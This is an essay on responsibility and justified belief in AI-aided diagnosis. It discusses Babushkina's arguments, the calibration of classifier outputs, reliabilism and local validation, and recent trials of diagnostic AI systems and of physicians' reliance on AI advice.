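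Doctors may also find the duties unfair. In the focus groups for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, patients wanted a physician to be responsible for decisions. The physicians accepted this, but pointed out that they do not control how the systems are designed or work. A duty to explain each output would be unreasonable, since developers often cannot explain them either. It is fairer to expect doctors to know how often a system errs and on which patients its makers tested it.

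Few works discuss the paper directly. Burton (2025), in *Potential legal issues arising from the use of artificial intelligence*, agrees that an AI system cannot realistically be blamed. But Burton reads Babushkina as attributing every incorrect result to a programmer's syntax error, so that the patient's claim would be against the system's creator. This reading is much narrower than the paper, which lists such errors as one cause among several and gives clinicians duties of their own. The UK legal test that Burton describes is closer to the paper, since it asks if a reasonable clinician would have trusted the system's output as this one did.

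### Liberty, determinism and machines

If determinism is true, everything that happens, including a doctor's misreading of a scan, follows from earlier events and the laws of nature. A strict reading of the condition about liberty would then rule out mistakes altogether, by doctors as well as machines.

Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, give a compatibilist answer, on which responsibility can coexist with determinism. Everyone's decisions have causes, but people are responsible when those causes operate in the normal way and they can respond to rules and reasons. Medical education and a heavy workload are normal causes in this sense, unlike hypnosis. The tired doctor would have looked again if a colleague had said "check the left lung", so the doctor was free enough to have made a mistake.

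This preserves the possibility of human mistakes, but it makes liberty a poor way to tell people from machines, since a program may also change its answer when someone points to the left lung. Verdicchio and Perin quote the legal scholar Christina Mulligan, who argues that if free will means that nothing external forced an action and that the agent did what it intended, the idea applies "almost equally" to autonomous robots, and a robot can be as blameworthy as a human. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders had earlier argued that artificial agents can be moral agents without having minds, though they did not call such agents responsible in the full sense.

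Verdicchio and Perin agree with Babushkina that people must answer for what AI systems do. They add that a responsible agent must be self-aware enough to regard an act as its own, which an AI system cannot do. They also claim that nobody would feel that the system was responsible for a harm. That is doubtful as a prediction, because participants in Kneer and Stuart's fertiliser experiment were willing to blame one. Mulligan's argument also has a gap, because it assumes that robots intend things. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether a machine can aim at a correct judgement, and liberty matters less than Babushkina's conditions suggest.

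Her wording also fits arithmetic better than medicine. A pocket calculator follows a path that guarantees the right answer, but doctors rarely have such a path to depart from, and the fixed path that a trained network follows does not guarantee a right answer. A better test is whether the agent could have met the standard of a competent professional but did not. Language models often pick their words partly at random, so the same patient may get different answers on different days, but this randomness is not a kind of liberty.

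### Systems that question patients

Π had one image and three labels. Newer systems can do a good deal of what Ω does.

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. Each began with a short summary. The doctor or program could ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, while a language model with the case file released only the findings requested. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a single language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the three most likely conditions, one picks tests to tell them apart, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and the other two watch costs and check for consistency. Running on OpenAI's o3 model, the system was right in 80% of cases, against an average of 20% for experienced generalists.

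A version of the study appeared in *Science* in October 2026. According to 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), the system scored about 83%, and doctors who could look things up scored about 36%. One patient had been falling for months, with weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone investigated nerve disease and ended with a vague mixture of causes. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to an earlier gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

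Those patients were case files, whereas Google's AMIE has interviewed real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 adults exchange typed messages with AMIE in the days before an urgent-care appointment at a Boston clinic. AMIE kept a list of possible diagnoses, chose questions to gather missing information, and summarised what patients had told it so that they could correct any errors. For the 98 who kept their appointments, reviewers worked out the final diagnosis from the records eight weeks later. AMIE's list included that diagnosis in 88 cases and ranked it first in 55.

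Physicians who did not know whether AMIE or a doctor had written each list found no significant difference in quality, though they rated the doctors' management plans as more practical and cost-effective. The study had no control group, and the doctors had received AMIE's summary before the appointment, so it does not show how well they would have done without the summary. Physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one, but they stepped in to clarify or correct a few things, including AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

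*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Satalkin, 2026) compared eight physicians with an AI system called Doctorina on 150 synthetic consultations in Polish. Doctorina's main diagnosis matched the reference diagnosis in 82% of the consultations, and the physicians' matched it in 57%.

Given these results, Babushkina's argument still applies to image classifiers, but not to diagnostic AI in general. AMIE cannot feel a swollen abdomen, but it takes a history, revises its hypotheses and gives the patient possible answers to "What is wrong with me?" Babushkina could reply that a language model only computes which words should come next, and so never tries to answer the patient. But one could dismiss Ω in the same way, since her neurons only pass on signals, so a fair comparison should describe both by the whole task they perform.

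Her demand for an explanation of the machine's further role still applies, because ownership involves professional obligations that good diagnoses do not create. AMIE would not have had to face the patient eight weeks later if its list had been wrong. The demand also applies to DxDirector-7B, a model that runs the whole diagnosis. *Reverse Physician-AI Relationship* (2025) describes how the model marks each step as its own or a physician's, so that people can trace a misdiagnosis to a step, and calls this accountability. In Babushkina's terms, this locates the error, which helps fix the system, but someone still has to decide who should have caught it.

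The argument about tools is harder to assess, because it may be true that tools cannot make mistakes, but it is less clear that these systems are only tools. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, distinguish physicians' mistakes from systems' malfunctions, much as Babushkina does, but they deny that a system which does most of the cognitive work is a simple tool. In one of their examples, a doctor sees no breast cancer in a scan, but the system reports an early stage of it. The doctor can see how the system reached this result and is not sure enough to reject it, so calling it a malfunction would be premature. Accuracy scores cannot settle whether MAI-DxO meets Babushkina's condition about aims, because that depends on what aiming at a correct judgement requires. The system meets the condition if revising a hypothesis in response to evidence is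 enough, but it may not if aiming also requires belief or understanding.

### AI in support of radiologists

A large Swedish trial tested a program much closer to Π. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the program scored each scan for risk, and one radiologist read most of the scans while two read the riskiest. Radiologists found 80.5% of cancers at screening with AI and 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms with AI. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though that difference could be due to chance.

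The trial is good evidence that pattern recognition can help when radiologists keep reading the scans, which fits Babushkina's remark that such techniques may be invaluable for parts of the diagnostic process. Π's limits also matter least in screening, because most of the women have no symptoms to explain and those with suspicious scans get further tests. But Babushkina adds that users should fully understand the technique's role and limits. The trial did not compare radiologists who had this understanding with radiologists who lacked it, so it does not show how much the understanding contributed.

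The results may also change what counts as a preventable mistake. Even with AI, radiologists missed about one in five cancers at screening, and some of those were probably invisible to any trained reader. But if radiologists with AI regularly find cancers that those without it miss, patients may come to expect the better standard. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts still hold the clinician responsible when AI only assists. It also describes an emerging argument that doctors could be negligent for not using an accurate system that would have prevented an error. A hospital that continues to rely on two radiologists without AI may then have to explain that choice to a patient whose cancer they missed.

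## When an AI output is a good reason to believe

A doctor can avoid misinterpreting an AI system's output only if there is a right way to interpret it. Babushkina and Votsis looked for one in a 2022 paper on AI-aided diagnosis. The paper contains an early version of ethics-through-epistemology, which bases ethical rules for AI on how its outputs relate to knowledge.

### What "85% pneumonia" means

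Babushkina and Votsis's main case is a deep neural network that processes a chest X-ray and outputs "85% pneumonia, 10% cancer, 5% tuberculosis". A doctor might infer that the patient most likely has pneumonia, conclude that it is pneumonia, and prescribe the treatment. Only the percentages come from the network, and Babushkina and Votsis think the doctor's reasoning already goes wrong at the first step, the inference that the patient most likely has pneumonia.

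The phrase could mean that 85 out of 100 cases like this one turned out to be pneumonia. They object that the network lacked the information to calculate such a frequency, because its training images were not a representative sample of patients and did not record how often each disease occurs. The diseases also overlap, since a patient can have both lung cancer and pneumonia.

"Most likely" could instead mean that the case is very much like pneumonia. Babushkina and Votsis reject this as well, because of what they call machine concepts. A person's word "dog" expresses an idea of dogs and refers to actual dogs. In a network, they argue, the corresponding elements are a label, a set of images and a pattern. The label only separates one set of images from another. Each image is a partial record of an animal at one moment, and it also includes the grass and the leash. The pattern is a weighted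 distribution of features across the images that share a label. The machine concept "85% dog" therefore refers to how far a new image has the features of the images labelled "dog", rather than to actual dogs.

They add that training creates a pattern instead of discovering one. Like Π, a network can always find some similarity between images, and they call this similarity trivial. They suggest treating the percentages as degrees of possibility, a notion from Lotfi Zadeh's work on fuzzy sets, where a thing can belong to several categories to different degrees. In Zadeh's example, Hans eating three eggs for breakfast is entirely possible (possibility 1) but not very probable (probability 0.1).

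Some of this goes too far, because training gives little weight to features that don't help separate the labels. If grass appears equally often behind dogs and wolves, it doesn't help the network tell them apart. If a network relies on snow, it is because snow did separate the wolves from the dogs in its training images, so the similarity is misleading but not trivial.

Testing can also justify reading the score as a frequency. Researchers could collect 1,000 new X-rays that the network scored at 85% for pneumonia and count how many of the patients have it. If the number is close to 850, the network is calibrated for such patients, and a doctor can treat the score as a probability. Chuan Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that modern networks were often overconfident, and that dividing all the raw scores by one well-chosen number before the softmax step largely corrected this. For example,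 if the raw scores are 2, 1 and 0, dividing them by 2 lowers the top score after softmax from 0.67 to 0.51 without changing the order.

Philosophers also disagree about what a machine's words refer to. Löhr (2025), in *Editorial of the Inaugural Volume of "Philosophy of AI"*, summarises an exchange about language models. Steffen Koch argues that these models can refer to objects and kinds without understanding or intentions, because they inherit reference from their training data. Mitchell Green replies that the theory behind this argument is controversial and limited in scope, and bases meaning on minimal communicative practice instead. If Koch is right, a similar argument might work for image classifiers, since the people who labelled the pictures used "dog" to refer to dogs.

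For someone deciding what to believe, this dispute matters less than how closely the output follows the facts they care about. Smoke is a good reason to believe that there is a fire, even though it does not refer to one. A man who shouts "wolf" whenever he sees snow does refer to wolves, but his shout is not a good reason to believe that a wolf is there.

Babushkina and Votsis derive several "epistemo-ethical constraints" from their analysis, which are ethical limits on AI-aided decisions that follow from facts and norms about knowledge. For doctors, these largely match the duties in Babushkina's paper on diagnostic mistakes: to understand the system, know its limits and not rely on it too much. Babushkina and Votsis pair each constraint on doctors with a responsibility for developers and marketers. They should describe realistically how the system arrives at its recommendations, without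 deceiving users about what it can do. They should also supply a manual describing the model, the data behind it and the range of cases to which it applies, and warn doctors to consider the output alongside other diagnostic procedures.

These constraints are sensible even if the theory of machine concepts is wrong. A doctor who treats only children needs to know whether the training images came from adults, whatever "pneumonia" refers to in the output.

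### From blame to prevention

*AI, decisions, and the reasons to believe* (Babushkina, 2025) extends the approach beyond medicine and proposes three shifts in how philosophers think about responsibility for AI. One is from actions to decisions. An action has already changed the world, but a person who has only made a decision can still change their mind if new evidence appears. AI systems contribute at this earlier point, by supplying something on which a person bases a choice.

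Babushkina also shifts the emphasis from assigning blame to preventing harm, because the person can still prevent a harm that has not happened yet. Much of the literature, including Matthias's work on the responsibility gap, is about who should answer for a harm after it has occurred. But a person can be sincerely ready to take the blame and still do nothing to avoid the harm. A father does not make a responsible choice by bringing home an unknown animal, even when he is prepared to pay the bills for any bites.

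Babushkina asks what a person needs to know beforehand to make the right choice. Other philosophers often ask whether a machine has the properties that responsibility requires, such as sentience or intentions. When they do discuss knowledge, they mostly ask what a person must have known for others to hold them accountable afterwards.

She does not dismiss the older questions, and she denies that using AI normally excuses anyone. In her view, people who use it remain free and can get the relevant information, so they may be to blame if they let their own judgement deteriorate. She cites Bradley's view that people are to blame for bad habits because they can revise them. But many users have less freedom and information than she assumes. A nurse cannot study training data that a manufacturer keeps secret, and may not be allowed to ignore a system that the hospital has bought.

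For the nurse, it may be more useful to begin with the designers, as Russo, Schliesser and Wagemans (2023) do in *Connecting ethics and epistemology of AI*. Their framework, "epistemology-cum-ethics", gives ethics and epistemology equal importance, whereas Babushkina gives epistemology priority. It asks designers to consider values explicitly at each stage, from design to assessment, in a way that everyone involved can inspect.

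### The dog and the wolf

In her central example, you will adopt an animal if it is a dog, but you cannot see it or a picture of it. Your only evidence is the output of a program called BCSE ("Best Classification System Ever"), which has processed a photo of the animal and given a percentage score for "dog". In the 2022 version, the animal is a present for your child and the output is "85% dog, 15% wolf".

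The program has a high reported success rate. You do not know that all the wolves in its training images stood in snow, and that it classifies an image as a wolf because of the snow. It does well on pictures composed the same way, but it may give a wolf photographed on grass a high score for "dog".

In 2016, Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a classifier like this to separate wolves from huskies. They showed ten of its outputs to 27 students who had taken a machine learning course. Two of the outputs were wrong, as the classifier had labelled a wolf without snow a husky and a husky in snow a wolf. Ten of the students trusted the classifier. After the researchers showed the students which parts of the images had most influenced the outputs, only three did.

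Babushkina works out what you should do by revising a decision rule twice:

1. If the animal is a dog, I adopt it. If it is a wolf, I do not.
2. If I am right that it is a dog, I have a good reason to adopt it. If I am wrong, I do not.
3. If the program's output is a good reason to believe that it is a dog, I have a good reason to adopt it. If not, I do not have a sufficient reason to choose either way.

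The original rule, to adopt the animal only if it is not wild, is sound in principle. But you cannot apply it directly, because you have only a belief about what the animal is, and that belief may be false. The second version makes this explicit. However, a mistaken belief can feel just like a correct one, so you cannot find out whether you are right by examining the belief. The last version depends on how good your evidence is, which you can investigate.

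These revisions rest on a distinction between reasons that explain an action and reasons that justify it. Wanting to please your child may explain why you adopted the animal, but it does not make the adoption right. The fact that the animal is a dog and not a wild animal would justify it. The same distinction applies to beliefs. "The advertisement impressed me" explains why you trusted the program, but a justifying reason would have to show that the program is a good source of information about animals. If someone later asks why you brought a wolf home, "I thought it was a dog" is not enough. You also have to explain why you thought so, and how that was an attempt to comply with the principle about wild animals.

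Babushkina concludes that anyone who uses an AI output to make a moral decision has a duty to evaluate that output as a reason for action. The duty is moral because other people may get hurt, and rational because without the evaluation you would be deciding by faith, emotion or luck. It is also a duty about knowledge, and includes taking reasonable precautions against being deceived. She leaves open whom you owe it to. It could be the people who depend on your decision, everyone who matters morally (a Kantian answer), or yourself as a moral agent (a Bradleyan one).

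Explanation tools like the one Ribeiro's students used can help with this evaluation if users understand what the tools show. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) argues that these tools are better understood as giving causal explanations, and that treating their results as a system's reasons may lead users to rely too much on the system. The classifier had no reasons, but learning that snow had caused its outputs was enough to show most of the students that it was unreliable.

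Babushkina's last rule leaves out how much is at stake. Suppose adopting a dog would bring a benefit $G$, adopting a wolf would do harm $L$, and $p$ is the probability that the animal is a dog. Adopting it is better than leaving it, on average, only if $pG>(1-p)L$, or $p>L/(G+L)$. If the harm would be fifty times as large as the benefit, $p$ has to be above 98%. Even a perfectly calibrated 85% would then be a good reason to believe that the animal is a dog, but not a good enough reason to adopt it.

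Her own, stricter conclusion is that AI "should never be employed without additional truth-validating methods" in responsible decision-making. On this view, someone deciding what to do with the animal should independently confirm that it is a dog before acting, or accept that they are taking a moral risk. An animal can stay at the shelter for another day, but a doctor whose patient is struggling to breathe may not have time for another test, and waiting is then also a risk.

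### Coin flips and track records

Babushkina supports this conclusion partly by comparing an AI output to a random passer-by's answer or a coin flip. Each may give you some reason to believe something, but none is reliable, and if the belief turns out to be true, that is largely luck.

Probability theory offers a way to test the comparison. New evidence multiplies the odds that the animal is a dog by a ratio:

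$$\frac{P(\text{evidence if it is a dog})}{P(\text{evidence if it is a wolf})}$$

A fair coin lands heads half the time whatever the animal is, so the ratio is 1 and the flip gives you no reason to believe either answer. If a classifier labels 95% of dogs as dogs and wrongly labels 5% of wolves as dogs, the ratio is 19, which turns even odds into a 95% chance that the animal is a dog. But if the classifier reacts only to snow and the photo shows grass, it will label the animal a dog whatever it is. The ratio is then 1 again, and the output gives you no more reason than the coin flip did. The comparison with a coin flip therefore holds for BCSE outside the conditions in which it works, but not for AI in general.

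Babushkina also objects that AI does not aim at truth and cannot guarantee a correct answer in a new case. A thermometer does not aim at truth either, yet people learn the temperature from it, and few medical tests guarantee a correct result. She makes a more reasonable demand when she notes that we can normally specify the conditions under which a method that allows some uncertainty will not mislead us. Most users of BCSE could not specify those conditions.

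A reliabilist holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer does not understand the process. People were justified in trusting their eyes long before anyone understood how eyes work. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma applied this idea to medical AI in 2021, arguing that doctors can be justified in trusting the results of an opaque but reliable system. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the distinction that Babushkina uses. It argues that a justification needs only justifying reasons, so people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

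Babushkina can answer that a good record may not carry over to new cases. Suppose the makers of BCSE test it on 500 dogs without snow, 480 wolves in snow and 20 wolves on grass. It gets only the last 20 wrong, so it is 98% accurate. At a shelter in summer, where every animal stands on grass, it labels them all as dogs, including any wolves.

Something similar happened in 2018, when John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia using X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34% of the images from one system showed pneumonia, against about 1% from the other. Networks could also tell almost perfectly which system an image came from, so the pneumonia network could do well partly by recognising the hospital. On new images from the same hospitals, it scored a patient with pneumonia higher than a patient without it about 93% of the time, but on images from a third hospital it did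 so only about 82% of the time.

A reliabilist can accept all of this, because a process that is reliable in one setting may be unreliable in another. The disagreement is about whether users need evidence that the system is reliable in their setting, or whether its reliability there is enough. That is a difficult question for a theory of justified belief. But someone who is about to act on the output and could hurt others should surely have such evidence, and a reliabilist can agree that this person has a duty to get it.

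Hospitals can test an AI system on their own patients before relying on it, a step called local validation. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used sepsis warning program this way at the University of Michigan's hospital and found that it missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

Local validation answers most of Babushkina's worry about new cases, but a system that makes no errors in 300 local cases could still have a true error rate of about 1%. A hospital may also see too few patients with a rare disease to test the system on them at all. A new scanner or a new virus can make the results out of date, so the hospital has to repeat the test. The hospital can validate the system only if it has another way to find out what was wrong with the patients.

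Validation therefore involves the kind of independent check that Babushkina asks for, but only on a sample of cases. A strict reading of her conclusion would require checking every case, which in many settings would defeat the purpose of the system. Someone who could easily look at every animal would not need BCSE. It seems better to let a well-validated system handle routine cases in the conditions where the hospital tested it, and to check individual outputs when an error would be especially harmful or the case is unusual.

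### When the doctor is the check

In medicine, the additional check is often the doctor's own judgement. This only works if the doctor notices when the AI system is wrong. In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from the language model GPT-4o. One group's advice was correct for all six cases, while the researchers deliberately put errors into the other group's advice for three of them.

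The physicians given correct advice averaged 84.9%, and those given partly wrong advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only half the cases contained errors, so the difference on those was probably larger.

The trial suggests that teaching physicians about AI, as the 2022 constraints require, will not be enough to stop them from following bad advice. It had no group without AI, so it does not show whether the wrong advice left physicians worse off than no advice. Some of the difference may come from the help they missed. Everyone had received the training, so the trial also does not show whether the training helped.

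It also matters whether the doctor judges the case independently. If a doctor and a program each get 10% of cases wrong, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in only 1% of cases. If the doctor always follows the program, both will be wrong in 10%, and the patient learns nothing more from their agreement than from the program's output alone. Hospitals could ask doctors to write down a provisional diagnosis before they see the output. That would take time, and it would help only where doctors have other evidence, such as the patient's history or an examination.
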